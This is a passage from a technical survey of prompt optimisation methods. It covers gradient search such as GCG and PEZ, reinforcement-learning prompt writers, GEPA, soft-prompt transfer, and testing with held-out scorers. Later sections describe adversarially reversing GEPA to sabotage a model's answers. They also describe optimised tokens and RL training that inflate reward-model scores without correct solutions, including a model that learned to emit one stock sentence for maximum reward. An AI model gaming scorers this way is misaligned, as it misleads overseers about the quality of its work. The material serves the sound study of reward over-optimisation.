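The three tokens were chosen to make the estimate fail. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) measured how well the estimate works in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They were doing feature visualisation, searching for text that strongly activates a chosen direction in a model's activations to learn what the direction represents. Their directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many directions, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing. One direction responded to text about Marvel films.

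GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a 2023 descendant of HotFlip, picks a random position, draws candidates at random from the tokens with the best gradient-based estimates, tests each with a forward pass and keeps the best. Because the draw is random, GCG sometimes tests tokens ranked well below the top.

Cardoso and colleagues revisited saved searches for 50 directions and tested new token swaps at each stage. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, those ranked near the top were hardly more likely to raise the activation than those near the bottom, although the largest improvements did cluster near the top. When the researchers drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates helped more often. Some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, still ranked near the very end.

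In a real model, the estimate is more useful than in the three-token example. It can narrow a vocabulary down to a thousand tokens, but it is too noisy to choose well among them, so those candidates still need to be tested.

A greedy search can get stuck even with testing, because it can reach a prompt that no single swap improves. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt. The median gap between the best and worst runs was 20% of the strongest activation that ordinary text had produced.

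ADAPT, their own method, tries to deal with both problems. It first builds several prompts one token at a time, keeping those that activate the direction most. In each later round, it chooses with equal probability between using the gradient to propose swaps and drawing replacements from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, so tokens with poor gradient estimates can still be tested. ADAPT also keeps prompts in three separate groups so that one early success does not replace all the others. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of 486 directions. BEAST, a search that uses no gradient, did so on 44%.

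### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the PEZ update, often with a new scorer. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) looks for words that make an image generator favour a particular group, such as men or women. It runs one step of image generation, passes the generator's internal activations to a classifier, and uses the classifier's gradient to update a few tokens near the end of the prompt. It keeps the best-scoring prompt from the whole run, whereas PEZ returns the last one. *POET* (2025) uses the update to find words that describe what a set of generated pictures has in common. For one set, the words included "apostle", "beard" and "bible", along with some gibberish.

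PEZ also serves as a baseline. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapted it to image classification by tuning 16 tokens that accompany each class name. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explores PEZ as an alternative to GCG and, for comparison, also tunes soft vectors without the real-token constraint. GCG has also spread to tasks that PEZ made popular. *TROPT* (2026), an open framework for text-search methods, uses GCG with CLIP as the scorer to find a prompt that reproduces a given picture in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

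Other work on image prompts has moved away from projecting at every step. The PH2P method delays the projection. *EDITOR* (2025) argues that projection breaks up meaning and gives unreadable prompts, so it starts from a machine-written caption, tunes continuous vectors and uses a trained model to turn them into text. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) criticizes PEZ, PH2P and EDITOR for tuning continuous vectors, which often end up where there are no valid tokens. The three-token run shows this happening to PEZ's continuous copy, but PEZ takes every gradient at real tokens.

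Several newer methods use no gradient. *Visually Guided Decoding* (2025) uses a language model, guided by CLIP, to write image prompts, and *PromptEvolver* (2026) improves prompts by evolutionary search. Such methods can work with models whose weights are not public. Gradient-guided search was already a small part of the field by early 2025. The survey by Li and colleagues lists 29 methods for finding discrete instructions. Of these, 13 rely on a language model to propose or revise prompts, nine use reinforcement learning and four use evolutionary search. The survey classes only three as gradient-based, which are AutoPrompt, PEZ and a method that estimates gradients by scoring nearby prompts.

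## How does reinforcement learning find a prompt without that gradient?

Reinforcement learning samples complete prompts made of real tokens, runs the frozen model with each one, and makes the prompts that scored well more likely to be sampled again. This avoids two problems with gradient-guided search, which needs access to the model's weights and whose estimates can favor the wrong token.

### The gradient for a policy that writes prompts

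A policy here is a model that writes a prompt by drawing one token after another from probabilities that training can adjust. If θ stands for its adjustable numbers, it writes the prompt z = (z₁, …, z_T) with probability

p(z; θ) = π(z₁) π(z₂ | z₁) … π(z_T | z₁, …, z_T₋₁),

where π is the probability of each token given the earlier ones. The average reward is J(θ) = Σ p(z; θ) R(z), summed over every possible prompt. The reward R(z) does not depend on θ, so

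∇J = Σ R(z) ∇p(z; θ) = Σ p(z; θ) R(z) ∇log p(z; θ).

The second step uses the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, and the result is the score-function gradient, an average that sampling can estimate. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so one sampled prompt contributes

R(z) [∇log π(z₁) + ∇log π(z₂ | z₁) + …].

Reinforcement learning takes derivatives of the policy's probabilities alone, so the frozen model and the scorer only have to return a number. The update multiplies the gradient of each prompt token's log-probability by the same reward, even for tokens that did not contribute to it.

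In the three-token example, A and B score 0 and C scores 1. The policy has one adjustable number (a logit) per token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits start equal, each token has probability 1/3 and the mean reward is 1/3. The derivative of a sampled token's log-probability is then 2/3 with respect to its own logit and −1/3 with respect to each of the others.

| Sampled token | Probability | Reward | Gradient estimate for the logits of A, B and C |
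|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| C | 1/3 | 1 | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) |
| Average | | 1/3 | (−1/9, −1/9, 2/9) |

A step of size 1 along the average raises the probability of C from 33% to 41%, and each further step raises it again. The policy compares the scores of actual tokens, so it isn't affected by the slope at A, which kept HotFlip, projected gradient and PEZ from reaching C.

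### What a large vocabulary costs

With three tokens, two samples are enough to reduce the standard error of C's gradient estimate to the size of the gradient itself. If one token in GPT-2's vocabulary scored 1 and the other 50,256 scored 0, the same precision would take 50,256 samples. Until the policy drew the good token, every reward would be 0 and it would learn nothing. If only one particular pair of tokens scored, the first success would take about 2.5 billion samples on average. The search is easier with real scores because they usually rise gradually, and a policy built on a language model need not start by choosing tokens uniformly.

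Scoring each sampled prompt also takes a lot of computation, because the frozen model has to run on a set of examples. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to write instructions for a frozen copy of itself. They sampled 16 prompts per update and tested each on every training question. With 30 questions and two answers to each, the frozen model generates 960 answers per update. Collecting the rewards took around 1,400 seconds per update with two answers per question.

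The answers vary by chance too, which adds noise to the scores. For N prompts tested on one question with M answers each, Gao and colleagues show that the expected variance of the measured scores is

(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) Σ (pₙ − p̄)²,

where pₙ is the true success rate with prompt n and p̄ is the average of these rates. The first term is luck and the second is the real difference between prompts. Suppose a model solves a problem 50% of the time with one prompt and 60% with another. With two answers per prompt, luck contributes about 25 times as much variance as the real difference. With 128 answers per prompt, the real difference contributes more than twice as much as luck.

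### RLPrompt

*RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find prompts of two or five tokens. The method treated the task model as a black box, so it could also work with models such as GPT-3 that were available only through a paid interface. The experiments used smaller models, mainly RoBERTa-large for classification and GPT-2 for rewriting text.

The policy is distilGPT-2, a frozen language model with 82 million parameters, plus a small trainable network inserted before its output layer. DistilGPT-2 converts the prompt so far into a vector of 768 numbers. The inserted network transforms this vector, and the output layer turns the result into a probability for each possible next token. Training changes only the inserted network's 3.1 million parameters, and it requires backpropagation through the policy but not through the task model.

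For sentiment classification, the policy starts from the single word "classification" and samples each token from its 256 most likely candidates. The finished prompt goes between a review and a blank, and RoBERTa's probabilities for filling the blank with "great" or "terrible" determine the reward. After training, the policy picks the most likely token at each position. The resulting prompt is ordinary text, so the inserted network is no longer needed.

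Deng and colleagues updated the policy with soft Q-learning instead of the score-function gradient. In their preliminary experiments, soft Q-learning often did better than common policy-gradient methods. It learns a value Q for each possible next token, which estimates the finished prompt's reward if that token is chosen. It also adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), where α sets the weight of the bonus. In the three-token example, the values are 0, 0 and 1, so the policy would choose C 58% of the time with α = 1 and 96% of the time with α = 0.25. The method still learns only from sampled prompts and their rewards, so it has the same drawbacks described above.

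The rewards needed two adjustments. In one task, GPT-2 had to change negative reviews to positive ones, or the reverse, while keeping their content. Some sentences need only one changed word and get high rewards with almost any prompt, while others get low rewards even with the best prompt. RLPrompt therefore samples several prompts for each sentence, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation, much as GRPO does with answers. Rewards of 90, 92, 94 and 96 on an easy sentence and 20, 22, 24 and 26 on a hard one both become −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Without this step, training collapsed easily, and it was still less stable after the researchers retuned the reward scale.

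The other adjustment deals with prompts that push every input into one class. For an example with the correct label c, RLPrompt calculates

gap = P(c) − (the highest probability of any wrong label).

The gap is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The reward is 200 × gap for a right prediction and 180 × gap for a wrong one, averaged over the training examples. If half the reviews are positive, a prompt that gives "great" a probability of 100% for every review gets a reward of 200 on one half and −180 on the other, for an average of 10. A prompt that gives the correct label a probability of 75% every time has a gap of 0.5 and gets an average reward of 100.

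This protection is incomplete. A prompt that classifies every review correctly, but gives the correct label a probability of only 51%, has a gap of 0.02 and earns 4, less than the useless prompt. Using the probability of the correct label as the reward would rank the two prompts correctly, at 0.51 and 0.50. In five training runs on each of two datasets, the piecewise reward still led to good prompts more consistently than a reward without the piecewise part. Deng and colleagues describe one-class prompts as a risk but do not measure how often they occur.

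Training a five-token prompt took 12,000 steps with 16 prompts sampled at each, or 192,000 prompts including repeats. Testing each one on 32 training reviews required more than six million classifications. The training took about four hours on one graphics card with RoBERTa-large, which has only 355 million parameters.

### Gibberish made of real tokens

The prompts that RLPrompt found for making reviews positive included "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" and "Difference experiences (- contrasting experience". Prompts for this rewriting task had an average perplexity of about 254,000 under GPT-2, which is about five times the perplexity of uniform guessing, though the values varied widely.

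The learned prompts also scored well with human raters, who gave the rewritten reviews a combined 4.63 out of 5 for content, style and fluency, against 4.49 for reviews rewritten with human-written prompts. Some of the learned prompts contain words that suit the task. Deng and colleagues often found "absolutely", "totally" and "downright" in prompts for sentiment, and "News", "Reports" and "Staff" in prompts for news topics. Other prompts have no apparent meaning, such as "imentariesariesaryary", with which RoBERTa-large sorted news articles into four topics with 80% accuracy.

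RLPrompt can only output real tokens, but its prompts may not be fluent, because the reward does not measure fluency and the trained network can steer distilGPT-2 away from probable text. Producing readable prompts required an extra restriction on the choice of tokens, which lowered the task score.

As with PEZ, using real tokens keeps the policy from exploiting the scorer's ratings of vectors that lie between token embeddings. But the policy can still exploit any error the scorer makes on real text, and a badly designed reward can favour a one-class prompt whatever its tokens are.

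### Training a language model to write instructions

More recent policies write whole paragraphs of instructions. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model to write prompts for a frozen gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The Qwen model receives ten questions with gpt-oss-20b's answers and whether each was correct. It then writes one prompt for the whole task, and its reward is the share of those ten questions that gpt-oss-20b gets right with the new prompt. GRPO compares eight prompts written from the same ten answers. Training took 50 steps and 12,800 prompts, each tested on ten questions.

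Singhal and colleagues first removed training questions that the frozen model answered equally well with good and bad prompts, because those questions provide no signal about which prompt is better. For some benchmarks, this removed up to half the training data.

The resulting prompts are readable. One prompt for difficult reasoning problems contains instructions to write out every step and not to use words such as "probably" and "maybe". Yet the reward did not measure readability, and the researchers did not use the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. The prompts probably stayed readable because the model that wrote them was already fluent and reinforcement learning ran for only 50 steps.

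The writer can produce a new prompt for another model after seeing ten of that model's answers. On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, the writer's prompts raised the accuracy of the larger gpt-oss-120b by an average of 12.3 percentage points. They lowered the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B by 3.4 points and of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.7, so some of what the writer had learned was specific to the gpt-oss models.

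### Rewriting prompts from written feedback

A reward reduces a long answer to one number and discards the information about what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, let a language model read the failures and revise the prompt instead. Nothing is trained. The search keeps a pool of prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few training examples.
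2. Collect the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. Ask a language model to diagnose the failures and write a revised prompt.
4. Test the revision on the same examples. If it does better, add it to the pool and score it on every validation example.

To choose which prompt to revise, GEPA finds the prompts that score best on each validation example, drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every example, and picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more examples. A prompt that solves an unusual case can therefore survive even if its average score is mediocre. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this selection rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the prompt with the highest average.

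According to the paper's subtitle, this kind of search can outperform reinforcement learning, but the experiments compare GEPA with GRPO applied to the model's weights, not with reinforcement learning that writes prompts. Across six tasks, GEPA averaged 54.9 with between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task, while GRPO averaged 48.9 with 24,000. GRPO did better on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, at 38% against 32%.

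GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, which all use a language model to improve prompts, have become common baselines. MIPROv2 proposes instructions and combines them with worked examples from successful runs. TextGrad has a language model criticise the current prompt and then apply the criticism, without computing a numerical gradient. *Explore More, Validate Less* (October 2026) still used MIPROv2 and GEPA as its reference prompt optimisers.

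*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trains a prompt writer with numerical rewards and also gives it written critiques of earlier attempts. The critiques are meant to help at the start of training, when few prompts earn a useful reward.

### How the two approaches compare

Two papers from 2026 compare GEPA with reinforcement learning over prompts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Gao and colleagues used Qwen models, and Singhal and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b.

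| Task | Frozen model | Before optimisation | GEPA | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | Qwen3-4B | 35.0 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| IFBench | Qwen3-1.7B | 24.5 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B | 47.0 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B | 35.6 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| PlanBench (stacking blocks) | gpt-oss-20b | 5.2 | 50.8 | 46.6 |
| JustLogic (deduction) | gpt-oss-20b | 48.4 | 65.5 | 53.0 to 54.4 |

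Neither approach wins on every benchmark. Singhal and colleagues' trained writer also beat both GEPA and TextGrad on Enigmata and on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning problems. In their tests, GEPA used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write its revisions and chose its final prompt on a validation set. The trained writer's scores are averages over ten prompts, with no such selection. On JustLogic, the writers had trained only on other benchmarks, whereas GEPA searched on JustLogic itself.

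Both approaches failed on AIME in Gao and colleagues' tests, and the variance formula suggests why. Testing a prompt on more questions averages out chance variation in its score, but on mathematics it also shrinks the real differences between prompts, because a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt with another. Gao and colleagues therefore trained on a few problems for which the choice of prompt mattered most. The best of five such selections, which contained two problems, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 47.0% to 54.0%. Another, which contained a single problem, lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 45.0%.

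The single-problem runs show that a fluent prompt can raise the training reward without being better overall. For Qwen3-1.7B, training on one AIME problem raised the success rate on that problem by 29 percentage points, while accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 35.6% to 34.1%. GEPA can overfit more visibly. One of its math prompts included a detailed rule about unit-length line segments between the x-axis and y-axis, which is of little use for other problems.

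Fluent prompts can also affect a model in ways their meaning does not suggest. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective to find harmless-seeming additions that made GPT-5 Mini fail. The resulting prompt kept the original instructions and added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

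## Which kind of prompt scores higher, and does the score carry over to other models?

Every discrete prompt is also a soft prompt, so soft prompts should score at least as high on the model used for tuning. They usually do, and often score much higher, but RLPrompt's five-token prompts beat soft prompts on several sentiment tasks.

### Scores on the model used for tuning

Wen and colleagues compared soft and discrete prompts on GPT-2 Large in 2023. They tuned either a soft prompt or ten real tokens to go in front of each text. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the better of two PEZ variants for each task. "Template only" means a fixed phrase such as "It was about" with no tuned prompt.

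| Task | Template only | PEZ | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two classes) | 80.8 | 88.1 | 93.4 |
| Amazon (product reviews, two classes) | not given | 87.8 | 94.7 |
| AG News (news topics, four classes) | 58.3 | 77.1 | 92.8 |

On AG News, the soft prompt made about a third as many errors as PEZ. The choice of discrete method mattered much less on the sentiment tasks, where projected gradient, FluentPrompt (projected gradient with random noise and a fluency penalty) and PEZ all scored between 87.4% and 88.3%. These scores are accuracies on texts outside the training set, so the soft prompts' higher scores did not come from exploiting flaws in a reward model.

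The advantage was smaller with less training data. With two AG News examples per class, or eight in total, soft prompts averaged 74.9% over 100 runs and PEZ with a fluency penalty averaged 70.9%. With four per class, the figures were 79.9% and 74.2%. The full training set then added about 13 points for the soft prompt but only about 3 for PEZ. (The small-data runs used three tokens after the text instead of ten before it, so part of the change may have another cause.)

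A difference in capacity would explain this pattern. Choosing ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary takes about 156 yes-or-no decisions, which limits how much information about a task a discrete prompt can hold. Ten soft vectors for the same model contain 12,800 adjustable numbers, so they can store more detail as the training set grows.

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger gap on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. With T5-small, the smallest T5 model, the best soft prompt in five trials reached 62%, while PEZ reached 38%, the same as no prompt. Patel and colleagues suspect that PEZ failed to converge. If so, its low score reflects a failed search rather than the limits of real tokens.

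The soft prompt may not have done much better. The two accuracies add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the soft prompt made T5-small give the same answer to every question and PEZ left it always giving the other. In that case, tuning the soft prompt only made the model give the more common answer.

### The case where discrete prompts won

Deng and colleagues reported the opposite result in 2022. They gave each method 16 training examples per class and used RoBERTa-large as the frozen model. The soft prompt had five vectors, in the same positions as the tokens of a human-written prompt. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

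| Task | Classes | Soft prompt | RLPrompt, five tokens | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 73.8 (10.9) | 92.5 (0.8) | 75.0 (7.6) |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 88.6 (2.1) | 95.1 (1.0) | 79.8 (8.3) |
| MR (film reviews) | 2 | 74.1 (14.6) | 87.1 (0.4) | 62.0 (0.8) |
| CR (product reviews) | 2 | 75.9 (11.8) | 89.5 (0.6) | 57.5 (5.8) |
| SST-5 | 5 | 40.2 (6.5) | 41.4 (3.2) | 27.8 (3.3) |
| Yelp reviews | 5 | 49.1 (3.1) | 44.8 (4.3) | 29.0 (5.0) |
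| AG News | 4 | 82.6 (0.9) | 80.2 (0.7) | 65.7 (1.9) |
| Average | | 69.2 | 75.8 | 56.7 |

AutoPrompt also finds real tokens but averaged 12.5 points lower than the soft prompts, so real tokens alone can't explain RLPrompt's higher average. RLPrompt's lead over soft prompts comes almost entirely from the four two-class sentiment tasks. On four further datasets the averages were close, at 68.0% for RLPrompt and 66.6% for soft prompts. On one of these, a ten-class set of Yahoo questions, the soft prompt scored 59.7% and RLPrompt 48.6%.

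A soft prompt can match RLPrompt's score on SST-2, because RLPrompt's five tokens would still score 92.5% if entered as vectors. Tuning either never reached a prompt that good or moved towards one that fitted the training examples better but new reviews worse. The tuned prompt scored even lower than the human-written prompt, which scored 82.8%.

Deng and colleagues suggest a shortage of data as the explanation. A two-class task provided only 32 training examples, while the Yahoo task provided 160, and they note that methods with continuous parameters did better on the larger sets. But in Wen and colleagues' tests, soft prompts beat PEZ with only 8 or 16 examples in total. Those tests used AG News, the one dataset that both papers tested with little data. Soft prompts also won on AG News in the RLPrompt experiments, so the kind of task may matter as much as the number of examples.

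The soft prompts also received less tuning than RLPrompt. Deng and colleagues report a single learning rate for the soft prompts and 400 passes through the training examples, which on SST-2 amounts to 800 updates and 12,800 classifications. RLPrompt's training needed over six million classifications, about 480 times as many. The researchers also used validation data to adjust the weights in RLPrompt's reward. They chose the best version of each baseline by validation accuracy, but a search over learning rates might have improved the soft prompts considerably.

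Overfitting is also plausible, since five vectors for RoBERTa-large contain 5,120 numbers, which were tuned on 32 reviews from SST-2. An overfitted prompt would label nearly all of those reviews correctly, while a poorly tuned one would not. Test accuracy alone does not distinguish the two, and the large standard deviations are consistent with both.

Black-Box Tuning, another baseline in the same experiments, is evidence that soft vectors are not the problem in themselves. It tunes soft vectors without gradients, and one version combines 50 of them with an ordinary text prompt. That version averaged 74.7%, 1.1 points below RLPrompt, and reached 89.1% on SST-2 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The version with five soft vectors and no text averaged 67.1%. The text may have kept the tuning stable, but the better version also had ten times as many vectors.

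### Moving discrete prompts between language models

Wen and colleagues tuned SST-2 prompts on GPT-2 Large, picked the five from each method with the best validation accuracy, and tested them on four larger models. OPT is a family of models from Meta, and T5-LM-XL is a T5 model with further training on plain text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Template only | PEZ, no fluency penalty | PEZ, fluency penalty |
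|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (used for tuning) | 80.8 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 73.9 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 72.5 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| T5-LM-XL, 3 billion | 52.8 | 61.1 | 63.3 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 58.7 | 71.7 | 72.4 |

Both sets of PEZ prompts raised every model's score. On the largest model, the prompts tuned with a fluency penalty added almost 14 points, nearly twice what they added on GPT-2 Large. But none of the larger models reached 80% with a transferred prompt, while the much smaller GPT-2 Large reached 93% with its own soft prompt. For someone who can tune a soft prompt on the model they intend to use, a transferred prompt is a poor substitute.

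Transfer can also fail. FluentPrompt's prompts lowered the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model to 70.4%, about 2 points below its accuracy with the template alone. The fluency penalty seems to help PEZ prompts transfer, but the differences on SST-2 were smaller than their standard errors. The difference was larger on AG News, where GPT-2 XL scored 67.6% with prompts tuned under the penalty and 59.5% with prompts tuned without it, though the latter figure had a standard deviation of 8.6 points.

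RLPrompt's gibberish prompts transferred between different kinds of model. Deng and colleagues trained two-token SST-2 prompts on three sizes of RoBERTa and four of GPT-2, then tested each prompt on all seven models. Prompts trained on GPT-2 Medium gave RoBERTa-large 90.5% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for prompts trained on RoBERTa-large itself. Since RoBERTa fills in blanks and GPT-2 predicts the next token, the prompts must have relied on something that both kinds of model had learned.

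Prompts generally moved better from small models to large ones than the other way. RoBERTa-base prompts scored 88.2% at home and 89.9% on RoBERTa-large, while GPT-2 Large prompts fell from 88.1% at home to 65.5% on distilGPT-2. (The chart's caption and axis labels disagree about which side shows the training model. These figures follow the axis labels, which match the description in the text.)

When the task was to rewrite text in another style, learned prompts beat random tokens on every model they were transferred to. Human-written prompts did worse than the learned ones on the small GPT-2 models but generally better on the two largest models. Stronger models may make better use of ordinary instructions. If so, the early results overstate how much gibberish learned on a small model could help a modern one.

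### Moving soft prompts

Newer work shows that a soft prompt can be used in a closely related model, contradicting Wen and colleagues, who called it impossible to use one in another model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) took soft prompts tuned on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, and used them unchanged in its successor, Qwen3.5-9B. The task was to find objects in pictures, scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100.

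For comparison, the researchers had the first model describe each soft prompt in words and gave the best description to the second model. The raw vectors scored higher than the descriptions on 18 of 20 datasets, by 2.3 points of mAP on average and by up to 9.9. On the other two, both methods scored below 4. Still, most of a soft prompt's benefit depended on the model it came from.

A written description is a weak baseline. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that their translations into text kept only 32% of a soft prompt's performance on average. A discrete prompt found by direct search might have transferred better than the soft vectors.

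*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) compares its method, POST, with a discrete-prompt baseline, DP-OPT. POST tunes a soft prompt on a compressed version of the large model and then transfers it. DP-OPT tunes a discrete prompt on a small model and uses it unchanged on the large one. POST scored significantly higher, even when DP-OPT used GPT-2 instead of the weaker compressed model. Soft prompts can therefore carry over when the two models are related or the method is designed for transfer, but only text prompts can be used unchanged in any model.

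### From CLIP to an image generator

The image experiment by Wen and colleagues was a harder test for the prompts, because a prompt tuned on CLIP's similarity score had to work in Stable Diffusion 2. The table shows the similarity between the generated pictures and their targets, measured with a second, larger CLIP model and averaged over five runs with 100 targets from each of four collections. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match.

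| Prompt | LAION (web images) | MS COCO (photographs) | Celeb-A (portraits) | Lexica.art (AI art) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, 8 vectors | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |
| PEZ, 8 tokens | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| CLIP Interrogator, 8 tokens | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| CLIP Interrogator, about 77 tokens | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |

CLIP Interrogator writes a caption and adds keywords from a bank of more than 100,000 phrases. The soft prompts did worse than PEZ on every collection, but they beat the eight-token captions on portraits and AI art, so they must have passed on some information about those pictures.

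PEZ prompts also overfit to CLIP, even though they are made of real tokens. Longer prompts always matched the target better on the measure used for tuning, but the generated pictures were best with sixteen tokens.

The soft prompts may have exploited CLIP's errors, which is the obvious reading of the table. Another possible explanation is that CLIP's similarity score and the image generator use different outputs of the same text encoder. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains that the encoder produces a vector for each token, but the similarity score uses only the vector at the end-of-text marker, after a final projection. StabilityAI, which released Stable Diffusion 2, describes the model as conditioned on the encoder's "penultimate text embeddings", which are the token vectors from the second-to-last layer. A soft prompt could therefore produce the right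 final vector at the end marker without producing usable vectors for the generator.

This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because it also applies to PEZ prompts, which still transfer well. Reading an earlier layer also doesn't seem to hurt results with ordinary text. *DiT-Air* (2025) reports that open text-to-image models commonly use the 23rd of CLIP's 24 text layers, and that generators built on layers 12, 18, 23 and 24 performed about equally well in its own tests. With real text, the earlier layers probably remain consistent with the final output because the encoder learned to process text that way. Soft vectors may lose this consistency, since they are tuned using only the final output.

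The image generator can use soft vectors. A 2022 method tuned them by backpropagating through the generator, and Wen and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as effective, though finding them takes a lot of computation. This suggests that the soft prompts failed because of what the tuning rewarded, not because a generator can only follow real words. The published figures don't show how much of the failure comes from errors in CLIP's scoring and how much from the outputs that the score leaves out.

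### Testing with a held-out scorer

To separate improvement from exploitation, one can keep the prompt and the model that uses it but score the outputs with a measure that played no part in the tuning. If both scores rise, the outputs have probably improved, but if only the original score rises, the prompt has probably exploited it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this test for models trained on rewards, where the gap between the scores from the optimised reward model and a held-out one measures the over-optimisation.

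A soft prompt can greatly improve the model it was made for and still be useless on others, so testing it on another language model doesn't show whether it improved the first. The Stable Diffusion experiment changed both the scorer and the model that received the prompt, so its low scores have more than one possible cause. Ajwani and colleagues' test with a second sentiment classifier separates these causes better, because GPT-2 Large generated the text both times.

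The raw gap between two scorers' scores can be misleading. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every output's true quality. It still ranks outputs perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. Wahi therefore recommends reporting both scores and, if they share a scale, checking how much the gap has grown since optimisation began.

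The held-out scorer also needs to make different mistakes from the scorer used for tuning. The two CLIP models in the image experiment both come from the OpenCLIP project and may share some mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than a check by people. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one, so no learned scorer is needed.

A readable prompt can also raise one score without improving another. Wahi cites a production system in which an edited prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit had added vocabulary that the judge favored. The system's precision in identifying defects, which did not depend on the judge's verdict, stayed the same.

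### Prompts optimised against reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) made exploitation easier to recognise by starting with wrong solutions to problems from the AIME 2024 competition. They inserted free vectors or real tokens to raise the score from a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. These insertions cannot correct a wrong solution, so any increase in reward is a scoring error.

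A single free vector substantially raised the average reward on Skywork-1.5B, the smallest of the three scorers. A single real token raised it only from 0.24 to 0.29, but longer sequences raised it far more. The table gives rewards with and without 100 optimised tokens, which were tuned on eight solutions from 2024 and then added to eight from 2025.

| Scorer | 2024, before | 2024, after | 2025, before | 2025, after |
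|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The sequences that raised Skywork-1.5B's reward were mostly formatting and mathematical connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Restricting the search to real tokens did little to prevent it from exploiting this scorer once it could use enough of them. The tokens also raised the reward on new problems, so a prompt that works on new inputs may still be exploiting the scorer if the scorer stays the same. Each set had only eight solutions, so the exact rewards are uncertain, but the rise from 0.305 to 0.924 is too large to dismiss.

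The two larger scorers resisted much better. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the Qwen scorer resisted because its reward for a solution is the score of the lowest-scoring step, and raising one step's score can lower another's. But a search that ends below its starting score has simply failed, which does not prove that no exploit exists.

Reinforcement learning can raise the reward while nearly all answers stay wrong. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small Qwen model's weights, not a prompt, on rewards from the same kind of scorer. With Skywork-1.5B as the scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. On new problems, rewording the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics cut the average reward from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The rest survived rewording,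 but it can hardly have come from better mathematics, because so few answers were correct.

With the Qwen scorer, the trained model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence is fluent and contains no mistakes, and it earned the maximum reward of 1.0 without solving any problem.

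## Can a tuned soft prompt be translated back into words?

A high score does not show what a soft prompt makes the model do. An engineer can at least read a text prompt and look for problems, but a soft prompt must first be translated into words. The obvious method is nearest-token projection, which replaces each vector in the prompt with the token whose embedding is closest. Khashabi and colleagues showed in 2021 that the resulting text may have nothing to do with the task.

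### Tuning a prompt to read as something else

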